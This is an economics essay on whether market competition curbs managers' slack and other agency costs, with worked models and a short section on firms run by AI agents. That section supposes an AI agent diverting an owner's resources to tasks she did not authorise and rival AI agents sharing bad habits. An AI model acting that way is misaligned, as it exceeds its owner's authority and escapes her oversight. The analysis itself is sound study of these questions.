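# Does market competition limit agency losses in firms, and would it do so in firms run by AI?

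## What owners lose by delegating, and why competition might limit it

The agency problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who has aims of its own and knows things the principal does not. The standard example is a company that shareholders own and managers run. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with Adam Smith's remark from 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, will not watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. Economists have since worked out what owners lose by delegating and what they can do about it, but they still disagree about how far competition limits these losses. The question now also applies to firms that people own but in which AI agents make most of the decisions.

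### One owner, one manager

Suppose the owner of a paint factory lives in another city and hires a manager to run it. The manager can work hard at finding savings or make little effort. The owner sees the year's profit but not the manager's effort, and profit also depends on the price of pigment and on luck. After a bad year, she cannot tell whether the manager was lazy or unlucky.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the classic model of this situation. The owner and manager sign a contract that ties pay to output. The manager chooses an action the owner cannot see, and then events beyond the manager's control occur. The action and events together determine output, and the owner pays the manager according to the contract. A flat salary would protect the manager from bad luck but give him no reason to work hard. If he instead bought the factory's output for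 a fixed fee, he would have a full incentive to work hard but would bear all the risk, which he dislikes. The best contract falls between these two extremes.

In the simplest version output is y = a + ε, where a is effort and ε is noise with variance σ², and pay is w = s + by, a salary plus a bonus rate b. Effort costs the manager c(a), so he works until the cost of a little more effort equals b. The bonus rate that gives owner and manager together the most is

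b* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures the manager's dislike of risk and c″ how quickly extra effort grows more burdensome.

For example, suppose c(a) = a²/2, so that c″ = 1, and rσ² = 1. If the owner could see effort, she would pay a flat wage for a = 1, and the two would share a surplus of 1/2. When effort is hidden, the best bonus rate is 1/2, effort falls to 1/2, and the surplus, after subtracting the manager's effort and the burden of risky pay, falls to 1/4. Half the surplus is lost even though nobody cheated. If σ² were halved, the surplus would rise to 1/3. Anything that helps the owner separate effort from luck is therefore worth money to her, and the presence of rival firms may help her do this.

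The model assumes that the owner can measure what she cares about. Usually she pays the agent based on a proxy, a measure that should track her goal but does not always do so. Gibbons describes how H.J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services not yet received, at some cost to the company. A good proxy leads the agent who pursues it to do useful things, and correlation with the goal does little to ensure this. Accounting earnings and a firm's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager who pursues only earnings will neglect anything that pays off in ten years.

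### What the loss consists of

Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of three items:

- **Monitoring** is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line, through audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as plain observation.
- **Bonding** is what the agent spends on guarantees, for instance by accepting limits on his own powers, which may also cost the firm a good deal now and then.
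- **The residual loss** is the money value of the gap that remains between the agent's decisions and the ones that would have served the principal best.

Suppose the paint factory's owner pays $50,000 for audits, the manager's guarantees cost $20,000, and his decisions still leave her $130,000 worse off than ideal ones would have. The agency cost is the total, $200,000. Trying to cut the $130,000 loss to zero would be a mistake, because past some point another dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar.

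Jensen and Meckling also asked who bears the loss. A founder who owns the whole firm pays a full dollar for every dollar of company money he spends on his own comfort. Once he has sold 5 per cent of the shares he pays 95 cents, and he will indulge himself a little more. Buyers foresee this. Suppose a firm is worth $10 million under its sole owner, and buyers expect $9 million once he has sold 40 per cent. They will pay $3.6 million for their share, and the founder keeps a share worth $5.4 million. The missing million is his. He therefore has good reason to invite the auditors in. (Jensen and Meckling thought office luxuries probably the lesser part of the conflict. A manager with a small stake may simply not bother to look for new ventures or learn a new technology.)

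They concluded from this that agency costs are wasteful only when compared with a world in which obedience costs nothing, a point people often overlook. By the same reasoning, one could call the scarcity of iron ore wasteful. Competition might still reduce agency costs.

An agency rent is what an agent gains, beyond the pay needed to hire him, because his information or actions are hidden. If a manager knows an easier way to hit his targets and the owner unknowingly pays him for the harder way, the difference is rent. Managerial slack, by contrast, is effort or cost savings that a manager could deliver but does not. The owner may lose far more through slack than the manager gains. For example, a manager might allow $100,000 of waste a year to avoid work he would have done for $10,000.

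### Waste inside firms

X-inefficiency is the older name for this kind of waste and some others. Leibenstein (1966) introduced it in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* after noticing how small the textbook loss from monopoly looked. That loss arises because a monopolist charges too much and people buy too little, and one estimate for the United States put it at no more than a thirteenth of 1 per cent of national income. Leibenstein suspected that firms lost much more by using their existing resources badly.

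Leibenstein's evidence was striking but patchy. Advisers from the International Labour Organization had rearranged plant layouts, work methods and pay in factories from India to Israel, apparently without extra capital, and unit costs often fell by more than 25 per cent. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years labour productivity in one was nearly double that in the other, until new managers began to close the gap with the same workforce. Leibenstein conceded that nobody had shown these firms to be typical, and that some of the gains came from new knowledge rather than new effort. But when advisers revisited some factories in India and Pakistan, they found the old methods back in use, which ignorance could hardly explain because the factories had already been shown better ones.

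The claim contradicted the standard assumption that firms minimise their costs. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts the fierce criticism that followed, led by George Stigler. Jensen and Meckling's remark about iron ore suggests one reason for caution, which is that some apparent waste would cost more to remove than it is worth. But that explanation is harder to apply to a refinery that improves sharply under new managers with the same workers.

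### The supposed cure

Leibenstein thought that people trade effort for a quieter life and better relations with colleagues when competition is weak, but do so less when it is strong because they then lose more by it. The belief that competition disciplines managers is much older than his article. *Does product market competition discipline managers?* (Alimov, 2023) traces it to Smith, who called monopoly "a great enemy to good management", and quotes a survey by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that calls competition in product markets "probably the most powerful force toward economic efficiency in the world". The usual reasoning is that managers must cut waste or their firms will fail.

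Jensen and Meckling denied that competition limits agency losses. They argued that a dollar saved is worth as much to the owner of a monopoly as to the owner of a firm with fifty rivals. Both owners will spend on monitoring until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar, so there is no reason to expect higher agency costs in a monopoly. Competition won't eliminate those costs either, because a firm goes under only if its rivals do better, and none will drive it out if they all have agency costs at least as large. Some accounts, including Alimov's, instead present the objection as a point about managers, who have the same wish to shirk in any industry.

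Jensen and Meckling accepted that both competition for the manager's job and the owner's freedom to sell the firm to someone who would run it better limit what a manager can get away with. They doubted only that competition for customers limits it further. They also allowed that an industry with enough owners who run their own firms would have no agency costs, so the argument about survival depends on rivals having equally high agency costs.

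Leibenstein's own model supports them here. In it, many small firms each set their costs based on the industry's average cost in the previous period. Suppose the lowest feasible cost is $60 a unit and each firm responds to an industry average of C with a cost of 40 + C/2. Starting from $100, the average falls to $90, then $85, and eventually settles at $80. Competition has cut costs by a fifth, but every firm still spends a third more than it needs to.

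Jensen and Meckling showed that owners want the same thing in both kinds of market, but this leaves open whether getting it costs them the same in both. If competition makes managers easier to judge, or gives managers their own reason to fear poor results, an owner who wants the same thing as before gets more for her money. In the model Baggs and de Bettignies build in *Product Market Competition and Agency Costs*, competition lowers what it costs shareholders to induce effort, but has no such effect where owner and manager are the same person.

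Competition could reach the manager, or the average firm, through four channels:

1. The owner can compare her manager's results with those of rivals who faced the same conditions, and so learn how much was luck.
2. Poor results are more likely to close the firm, and a manager who would lose by its closure works harder to prevent it (the liquidation threat).
3. Rivalry changes what a cost saving is worth to the owner, upwards if lower costs win customers from rivals and downwards if rivals have left her few customers to serve.
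4. Badly run firms leave the market through bankruptcy, liquidation or closure, which economists call exit.

The first channel requires other managers to compare with. A monopolist cannot set its top manager against others in a contest, and Farrell (2001), in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, traces a substantial loss of efficiency under monopoly to this. The third channel can work in either direction. Formal models of these channels go back at least to Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, and not all of them support the common belief. Alimov cites one by Klaus Schmidt in which managers' incentives strengthen at first but may weaken as competition grows further.

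### Better managers or fewer bad firms

Exit, unlike the other channels, can lower an industry's average cost without any manager changing how a firm is run. Suppose two paint factories of equal size make a can for $10 and $14, an average of $12. If a new rival arrives and both managers cut their costs by a dollar a can, the average falls to $11. This is an incentive effect, a change in how existing firms behave. If instead the $14 factory closes and the other changes nothing, the average falls to $10. This is a selection effect, and a researcher who saw only industry averages might mistake it for an incentive effect.

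An incentive effect saves money for the owner of a badly run factory, but selection may leave her with nothing. Selection protects her only indirectly, if she can invest in the kind of firm that survives or if the prospect of closure improves her manager in time. It also works only if firms differ, so Jensen and Meckling's point about equal agency costs applies to it.

### The obedient manager and the river

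Everything so far concerns what the owner loses. Other people can lose too, and a perfect agent does not prevent it.

Suppose the paint factory pays $2 million a year to dispose of its waste safely. Dumping the waste in the river would cost only $200,000 but do $6 million of damage to people downstream, and no law or lawsuit makes the factory pay for that damage. The owner wants only profit, and her manager, who does exactly what she wants, dumps the waste. The agency cost of this decision is zero and profit rises by $1.8 million, but the world as a whole is $4.2 million worse off. The $6 million is an external harm, which is a cost that a firm imposes on people outside it and that does not appear in its accounts.

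If the factory's manager keeps paying for safe disposal as a matter of conscience, against the owner's wishes, he is a bad agent from the owner's point of view, even though the $1.8 million agency cost prevents $6 million of external harm. Jensen and Meckling listed charitable contributions among the benefits that managers take for themselves at the firm's expense, along with office furnishings and inputs bought from friends.

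Competition may then make matters worse. A factory that dumps its waste can undercut one that does not, so a manager who objects to dumping comes under pressure to give in or see the firm close. All four channels respond to the firm's private costs, whatever the source of those costs. If a fine or disposal charge made the factory pay the $6 million, the same pressure would discourage dumping. Competition can therefore protect a firm's owner while failing to protect everyone else.

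### When AI agents run the firm

An AI-run organisation is a firm, or a unit that works like one, in which people are the owners and AI agents make most operating decisions. An AI agent here is a program that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision. The owner still delegates to something that may know more than she does and may pursue a different goal. An AI agent would not be tempted by office luxuries such as thick carpets, but it could still divert her resources to a task she did not authorise. Jensen and Meckling's 1976 list of managerial perks included an unnecessarily large computer to play with.

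The speed of decisions might matter because the channels work through results, which take time to appear. Between one set of monthly accounts and the next, a manager who makes twenty decisions each working day makes about 400, while an AI agent making twenty a minute around the clock makes more than 860,000. Rivals' figures arrive quarterly at best, and bankruptcy can take years. These intervals would be too long for the AI agent, but software might also let the owner check far more often, so faster decisions need not mean larger losses.

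Culture might matter because, as Leibenstein observed, labour contracts rarely spell out everything a job requires, and custom and authority fill much of the gap. Organisational culture is the shared habits and norms that determine how members act when no rule or contract does. An owner who hires people can guess many of those habits because she grew up among similar ones. AI agents would get theirs from training and perhaps from working with one another, so the owner may have little idea what they are. If rival firms ran on copies of the same model, they could share the same bad habits and have similar agency costs, in which case, on Jensen and Meckling's argument, none would drive the others out.

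## Models of how rivalry changes a manager's effort

In 1983 Hart tried to formalize the old belief that competition reduces managerial slack. In his model, competition reduces slack only by lowering prices, not by making anyone fear bankruptcy or by letting owners compare managers.

### A price that falls when costs do

Hart models an industry of many firms whose costs move together. When pigment gets cheaper for one paint factory, for example, it gets cheaper for all of them. Owners run some firms and waste nothing, while hired managers run the rest. Hart defines competition as stronger when the ratio of owner-run firms to managed firms is higher.

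In their survey *The Theory of the Firm*, Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) spell out Hart's assumptions about managers. A manager learns what his inputs will cost before he decides how hard to work. Cheap inputs can replace effort, so he can work less when their cost falls. His pay depends only on his own firm's profit. Pay beyond what he needs to live on has no value to him, while anything less would be a catastrophe.

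Suppose a factory sells paint at $10 a can, and its manager earns his minimum income if profit reaches $1 a can. A can costs $10 to make if he does nothing, so he has to cut costs by $1. Then the cost of pigment falls by 60 cents a can. If the factory has no rivals and keeps its price at $10, he now has to save only 40 cents. If it has owner-run rivals, they expand as their costs fall, which lowers the price. If the price falls by 45 cents, he has to save 85 cents, because the lower price offsets most of the saving from cheaper pigment.

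In this example the owner makes $1 a can either way. The manager's extra work goes to the customers, who pay 45 cents less. (Hart's full argument is more complicated, because owners also adjust their managers' contracts to the state of the market. Average slack still ends up lower than under a monopolist with the same kind of manager.)

Few executives live at the edge of subsistence, though one who wanted only to hit a fixed target would behave much the same way. Hart's result depends on this assumption. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, kept the framework but changed the manager's preferences, and found that competition may make the incentive problem worse. Holmstrom and Tirole, who had read an earlier version, describe the change as making managers more responsive to money, and the result as an exact reversal of Hart's. Hart's manager does not respond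 to bonuses. When a manager does, the owner has to decide how much effort to pay for, and she may not want to pay for more as the number of rivals grows. Scharfstein concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

### Rivals as a yardstick

Hart also assumed that the owner can't write the market price into the manager's contract, though a real owner might well do so. In his model the price reveals the industry's costs exactly, so an owner who tied pay to it would know that pigment had become cheap. Holmstrom and Tirole thought the restriction was hard to defend as a description of real firms, but useful for isolating what competition does through profits alone.

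Rivals' results can tell an owner much the same thing as the price. Relative performance evaluation means paying a manager according to how his results compare with those of others in similar circumstances. In the simplest version, manager i's output is

x_i = a_i + θ + ε_i,

where a_i is his effort, θ is a shock that hits every firm alike, and ε_i is his own firm's luck. The owner cannot see any of these separately. But if she subtracts other firms' output from her own firm's, θ drops out.

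We can estimate this benefit with the earlier bonus formula. Assume that rσ², the noise weighted by the manager's dislike of risk, is still 1, and that four-fifths of the noise comes from the shared shock θ and one-fifth from the factory's own luck. An owner who bases pay on the difference between her factory and a single rival removes θ but adds the rival's luck.

| What the owner compares her factory with | Noise left (rσ²) | Best bonus rate | Surplus |
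|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One rival | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| The average of very many rivals | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| One rival whose luck is unrelated | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the two factories have no shock in common, so the comparison only exposes the manager to someone else's luck. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove the general result in *Prizes and incentives*. When outputs are independent, other managers' results contain no information about a manager's effort, and the owner does best to pay him on his own output alone.

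Holmstrom and Tirole use this argument to answer Jensen and Meckling. The owner of a monopoly may have as much reason as any other owner to curb slack, but she has less information to do it with.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1981, published in a journal in 1982) concludes that setting agents against each other is useful only for the information it yields: "Competition per se is worthless." Two paint factories on different continents, with no customers in common, would still serve well as yardsticks for each other if they bought pigment on the same world market. Comparing two factories that compete for every customer in one town may give their owners little information if one makes paint from oil and the other from chalk.

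Owners can also use rivals' results more crudely, by holding a contest in which pay depends only on rank. The manager with the better result gets the larger prize, however good or bad the year was. Nalebuff and Stiglitz liked contests because managers' effort adjusts to new conditions without a new contract. If a new machine makes paint easier to produce, for example, every manager works harder for the same prizes. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also found that with many contestants, a penalty for the worst performer motivates people better than a prize for the best. But in some contests where luck plays little part, adding contestants intensifies rivalry until it uses up the entire surplus.

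Comparison with competitors may motivate managers even when their contracts don't tie pay to it. Managers care what future employers think of them, and in a model of Holmstrom's that the survey describes, they work harder when those employers can judge their performance more clearly. Competitors' results from the same year make that performance easier to judge. The same concern for reputation can also lead a manager to pick investments that make him look good but earn the owner little.

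Paying a manager for his performance relative to the industry can distort his decisions in ways that a model of effort alone leaves out. He stops caring about shocks that hit the whole industry, though these matter when he decides whether to build a new plant. He may expand the firm past its most profitable size because doing so hurts its rivals. He may also copy them, since failing with an unusual choice is more embarrassing than failing with a common one. Holmstrom and Tirole suggested that the heavy bank lending to developing countries, which had gone badly, might be an example of such copying.

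Owners can also use managers' pay contracts to soften competition, which benefits the owners at their customers' expense. Suppose an owner pays her manager in a way that discourages price cuts, and she lets her rivals see the contract. The rivals know that he will not undercut them, so they raise their own prices too.

### What the manager stands to lose

Rivalry can also change effort by making the manager poorer or less secure. Hermalin (1992), in *The Effects of Competition on Executive Behavior*, treats shirking as something an executive consumes, like a larger house. Suppose a manager expects to earn $400,000 and takes most Fridays off, which loses him $40,000 in bonus. If new rivals cut his expected pay to $200,000, he may start working Fridays because he now needs the bonus more than the time off.

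This effect reduces shirking only if competition lowers the executive's expected income and shirking is a normal good, meaning one that people want more of as they get richer. Hermalin separates four effects of competition on executives' behaviour and finds that each could increase or reduce shirking. He concludes that theory does not definitively support the common presumption that competition reduces it. He also finds that giving shareholders more bargaining power can both reduce the agency problem and make it respond more to competition, which suggests that competition and good governance may sometimes reinforce each other.

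Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, adds the threat of liquidation. Competition makes closure more likely, which gives the manager a stronger reason to work hard. But competition also lowers profits, and the owner of a less profitable firm may no longer find high effort worth paying for. Competition can therefore raise or lower the manager's effort overall.

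A simplified version of Schmidt's model shows how the two forces combine. The manager chooses the probability p that the firm has low costs. Reaching p costs him kp²/2 in effort. He gets a bonus w if costs turn out low, and keeping his job is worth B to him. High costs close the firm with probability l, while low costs keep it safe. He therefore maximises

pw + [1 − (1 − p)l]B − kp²/2.

He stops where a little more p costs him as much as it brings in, which gives

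kp = w + lB.

Fear of closure, lB, enters this equation in exactly the same way as the bonus, and the owner does not have to pay for it. She gains D if costs are low. Neither side minds risk, and she cannot charge the manager for the job or pay him a negative bonus. She picks the bonus that maximises p(D − w), knowing how he will respond, and the result is

p = (D + lB) / 2k.

Let k = 100 and B = 40, with money in thousands of dollars. The figures in the table are chosen for illustration.

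| Market | Gain from low costs (D) | Chance that high costs close the firm (l) | Bonus (w) | Probability of low costs (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Moderate rivalry | 56 | 0.5 | 18 | 0.38 |
| Intense rivalry | 26 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 |

Moving from monopoly to moderate rivalry only slightly reduces the owner's gain from low costs, but it puts the manager's job at risk. The threat of losing his job raises p by 0.10, while the owner's smaller gain lowers it by 0.02. When rivalry goes from moderate to intense, the threat adds only another 0.02, while the fall in D lowers p by 0.15. The manager then works almost entirely to keep his job, because his bonus is only $1,000.

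Schmidt gives an example with the same shape, in which effort may rise as the first competitors join a monopolist but eventually falls once competition becomes too intense. He also identifies circumstances in which more competition always reduces slack, so the hump does not occur in every case.

The loss from delegating can grow even when the manager works harder. In the simplified model, the p that maximizes the owner and manager's combined gain is (D + lB)/k, twice what the manager supplies in every row of the table. Because the owner can't observe effort, the two lose a quarter of the gain they could have had in each market. This loss is about $4,500 under monopoly, $7,200 under moderate rivalry and $3,100 under intense rivalry. It is largest where the manager works hardest, because the possible gain is also largest there.

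The threat of closure also depends on good work making the firm more likely to survive. In Golan, Parlour and Rajan's *Competition, Quality and Managerial Slack*, slack rises if competition makes failure more likely, which runs against Schmidt's result. The simplified formula suggests one way this could happen. If the firm might close even with low costs, the threat motivates the manager only through the difference between the chances of closing with high and low costs. Suppose that under intense rivalry the firm closes with probability 0.6 if costs are high and 0.4 if they are low. The fear term falls from 24 to 8, and p from 0.25 to 0.17. The threat gives little reason to try to a manager who expects the firm to close whatever he does, and none to a manager who places no value on the firm's survival. The second case matters once the manager is an AI agent.

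### How much business a saving applies to

Schmidt's D, the owner's gain from low costs, depends on how many customers she serves. Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, analyzes how D changes when firms can enter and leave freely. With a fixed set of firms, closer competition has two opposing effects on D. A firm with lower costs can undercut its rivals, and it takes more of their customers when the products are much alike (business stealing). But closer competition also lowers the rivals' prices, so the firm has less to gain.

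In Raith's model, firms can enter and exit the market freely, and as a result owners always give managers stronger incentives when products become closer substitutes. For example, if twelve factories each sell a million cans a year, cutting the cost of a can by ten cents is worth $100,000 a year to each of them. When their products become more alike, margins shrink. Four factories can't cover their fixed costs and close, and the other eight now sell 1.5 million cans each. The same ten-cent cut is then worth $150,000 a year to each remaining factory, so its owner has more reason to offer the manager a strong bonus for finding it. Raith finds that a larger market also strengthens incentives.

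Cheaper entry has the opposite effect, though a newspaper would probably call both changes more competition. If a government scraps an expensive licence and the twelve factories become fifteen, each sells 800,000 cans, so the saving is worth only $80,000 and bonuses weaken.

Raith's model also gives a reason why strong bonuses and risky profits might occur in the same industries. In the model, fiercer competition both makes profits more volatile and strengthens incentives, so the two rise together even though the risk does not cause the stronger bonuses. The basic formula for the bonus rate would predict weaker bonuses where profits are riskier, because noise makes bonuses more expensive.

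Raith's result about market size depends on how customers behave, which differs between industries. Etro (2026), in *Moral Hazard and Competitive Paradoxes*, rebuilds the free-entry model with a standard form of demand in which firms charge the same percentage over cost however many of them there are. Doubling the market then doubles the number of firms but leaves each firm's size, bonus and effort unchanged, so Raith's result disappears. It returns under other forms of demand, including one close to Raith's own.

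Etro also finds, more surprisingly, that managers can work harder when owners see their effort less clearly. Incentive pay becomes more expensive, so fewer firms enter and those that do are larger. A cost saving then applies to more sales, so effort is worth more. In one example, with an entry cost of 1, the market has room for 23 firms when owners see effort perfectly. If the variance of what owners observe rises from zero to 2.5, only 8 firms remain, and each manager's effort rises from 2.8 to 5.2. Customers and society as a whole are still worse off. Effort rises only when it does not become burdensome too quickly and cost savings win enough extra sales. The result is another reason not to treat managers' hard work as proof that the agency problem is under control.

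When entry is free, firms keep entering until their earnings after paying managers just cover the cost of entry. In Etro's model, owners therefore only recover that cost, whether or not their managers work hard. If stronger incentives lower costs, customers benefit through lower prices.

Entry may affect incumbent firms differently. Dam and Robinson-Cortés (2020) model incumbents that face newcomers after deregulation and commit to their output before the newcomers do. These incumbents respond to entry by offering their managers stronger incentives. In Raith's model, no firm commits first, and cheaper entry weakens incentives.

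### Which assumptions decide the sign

Metcalf and Simpson (2009), in *Competition, Contracts, and Innovation*, note that competition changes both the return on a manager's innovations and the cost of getting him to innovate. Many of the models mix these two effects. Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, separates them in a model of two firms, each with an owner and a manager who works or shirks and then succeeds or fails.

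Suppose the managers of two rival firms each succeed with probability 0.6 if they work and 0.3 if they shirk, and working costs a manager the equivalent of $30,000. An owner who looks only at her own firm has to offer $100,000 for success, since working raises its probability by 0.3. On average she pays $60,000, half of which is rent. Now suppose the firms' luck is related, so that the probabilities of both succeeding and of both failing are each 0.05 higher than if their outcomes were independent. She can instead pay only when her manager succeeds and her rival's fails. If the rival's manager is working, her manager's effort raises the probability of that outcome from 0.07 to 0.19. A bonus of $250,000 is then enough to make her manager work, and it costs her $47,500 on average.

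If success is worth $170,000 to the owner, the extra 0.3 of probability is worth $51,000, which justifies the comparative bonus but would not have justified the ordinary one. If tougher rivalry then cuts the value of success to $150,000, the extra probability is worth only $45,000, and she lets her manager shirk, even though she knows as much about him as before. Market structure determines whether any of these contracts is worth offering, but in Ivars's model the form of the best contract depends only on how the two firms' luck is related. If there is no relation, the owner should ignore the rival, and if the relation is negative, she should pay when both managers succeed.

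So it matters a good deal whether rivals make a manager easier to judge, and the models disagree about this too. The yardstick models assume a shock that hits every firm alike. Golan, Parlour and Rajan (2015), in *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance*, build a model in which competition makes it harder to infer from a firm's output what its manager did, so effort costs more to induce. Both could be right about different industries. A change in pigment prices reaches every paint maker in the same month, while a new rival's advertising campaign may hurt one factory but not another, leaving the first one's owner unsure whether her manager is at fault.

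The models also differ in what they mean by competition. Hart means more owner-run firms, while Schmidt's example adds competitors to a monopoly. Baggs and de Bettignies, who find that competition makes effort cheaper to induce, keep the number of firms at two and make their products closer substitutes. In Raith's model, closer substitutes and cheaper entry have opposite effects on effort, so the number of firms in an industry is unlikely to predict effort on its own.

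All of these models' results depend on the manager's preferences. Scharfstein reversed Hart's result by changing only those preferences. In Hermalin's model the executive has to want less leisure when he is poorer, and in Schmidt's the manager has to mind losing his job. These are reasonable guesses about people, but theory cannot establish how strong each motive is, so that question needs studies of real firms. In Golan and colleagues' model, a firm can become more valuable while slack increases, so a study that tracks only firm value may miss the change in slack.

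## Exit as a filter on badly run firms

Exit can improve an industry whatever its managers want, as long as badly run firms close more often than well-run ones. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gives an extreme example. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by different roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though the travellers chose their roads at random. If the petrol stations were on another road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, without any driver having changed route.

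Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses less labour per machine than the average firm did before.

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman used this to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that a business whose habits happen to match profit maximisation will prosper and gain the resources to expand, while one whose habits do not will shrink unless outsiders keep adding money. Economists could then treat firms as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers were thinking.

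This filter can work even if no firm goes bankrupt. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose 1982 book developed the evolutionary approach most fully, looked at how firms grow out of retained earnings, the profits they keep and reinvest. If two paint factories start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 6, the faster one has about two-thirds of their combined capital after 20 years.

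### What survival rewards

Alchian made a weaker claim than Friedman. He argued that a firm survives by making positive profits, even if it could have made more, and that it makes them by doing better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Jensen and Meckling's argument about equal agency costs rests on the same point.

Firms may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. We can therefore infer little about a firm's management from its having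 survived a century unless we know how many firms started out with it.

Winter's further objection to Friedman's argument was that selection works only if behaviour persists. Suppose each factory's manager tosses a coin every January to decide whether to control costs that year. The factories that controlled costs last year are more likely to have survived, but half of them will be wasteful this year, the same share as among the other survivors. Bankruptcy has removed some wasteful firms without making the industry any less wasteful. Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit or from chance, but his argument works only if it comes from something like habit.

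Even when firms' habits persist, which habit is most profitable can depend on market conditions, as Nelson and Winter noted. A factory that stocks a year's supply of pigment will do best when pigment prices jump and worst when they are steady. Several years of steady prices could therefore eliminate the firms that would have coped best with the next shortage.

### Firms that last and firms that pay

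Friedman's conclusion can fail even if habits persist and everyone agrees on which ones are profitable. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled an entrepreneur who raises money for a firm with uncertain earnings. The firm fails if its capital runs out. The entrepreneur decides how much cash to pay out to investors and himself, and how much to keep as protection against a run of losses.

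Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value today of everything the firm will pay out. A firm maximises it by paying out nothing while its capital is below some critical level, and paying out everything above that level. Beyond that level, the safety gained by keeping another dollar in reserve is worth less than paying it out now. But because capital can then never rise above the critical level, a profit-maximising firm is certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses uses up its capital.

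A firm that pays out less than it earns on average has a chance of lasting forever, because its reserves can grow without limit. If its earnings average m a year with variance s, and it starts with capital y and pays out a steady w a year, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y / s],

provided m is greater than w.

Suppose a paint factory earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. It starts with $4 million in reserves, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Dutta and Radner's formulas give the following results.

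| Policy | Chance of never failing | Value of the payouts today |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $8.4 million | 0 | $14.9 million |
| Pay out $500,000 a year | 63% | $7.3 million |

The factory that may last forever is worth about half as much as the profit-maximising one to the people entitled to the payouts. An owner who judged managers by whether their firms survived would therefore pick the manager of the less valuable factory. But the profit-maximising factory in this example lasts about 110 years on average, so the theorem may have little bearing on industries that change completely every few decades.

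In the model, investors fund an entrepreneur who hoards cash if his firm is productive enough. Suppose the market requires a firm to return $1.20 in present value for each dollar invested, and his could return $1.50. He can give up 30 cents of that to caution, or to something else he cares about, and still attract investment. This slack disappears if others can copy the most productive firm without limit or delay, because investors then never need to accept a lower return. Even a short delay in copying restores the slack.

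Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model, though they acknowledged that shareholders might remove a manager who piled up too much cash if a takeover cost little enough. Firms in the model compete for capital but not for customers. Their preliminary work on competition for customers suggested that it would guarantee neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximisers.

### When the money follows the wrong people

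Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reached a more favourable conclusion about firms that can grow only from their own earnings. In their model, each owner has one firm and divides its revenue between his own consumption and next year's inputs. If two owners are equally patient, a profit-maximising firm that consistently earns a higher return than the other drives the other out of business.

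The industry may still work badly. As profitable firms grow, they produce more, which changes prices and so changes which firms are profitable. Output can cycle indefinitely, and in one of Blume and Easley's examples the economy produces less than its resources would allow even though only profit maximisers remain. They agree with an earlier critic, Tjalling Koopmans, that economists who base their belief in profit maximisation on natural selection should model the selection process itself.

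Adding a capital market weakens the case for selection. If all investors judge firms correctly, they never fund a badly run one, so selection has none to remove. If investors disagree, some will fund badly run firms, and those firms disappear only if the mistaken investors run out of money. Blume and Easley give examples in which these investors instead grow richer and keep the firms they favour in business.

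Whether mistaken investors lose their money depends partly on what people can trade. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that investors with accurate beliefs win out over mistaken ones, all else equal, when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Real markets are incomplete because, for example, investors can't buy a claim that pays out if a particular factory's manager turns out to be lazy.

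Patience matters as well. In a conference paper, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader in a complete market a survival index,

log β − I,

where β measures patience (the weight a trader gives to next year relative to this one) and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest one eventually loses almost everything.

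Suppose pigment runs short in 60 per cent of years. Claire knows this, while Daniel thinks the figure is 50 per cent, which makes his I about 0.02. If they are equally patient, Claire's wealth grows about 2 per cent a year faster than Daniel's on average, and in the long run she holds nearly all of it. But if Claire's β is 0.95 and Daniel's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Because his index is higher, Daniel ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price of insurance against a shortage comes to reflect his mistaken estimate of 50 per cent.

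### Too late for the owner

Even when the right firms close, they may close too late to help their owners. Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, argued that new technology, deregulation and global competition since 1973 had left many industries able to make more than they could sell, so some firms had to shrink or close. In 1976 he had doubted that competition for customers reduces agency costs. In 1993 he thought this competition would eventually force firms to shrink or close, but at "large, unnecessary costs". By the time customers had left, there was often little of the firm's value to save.

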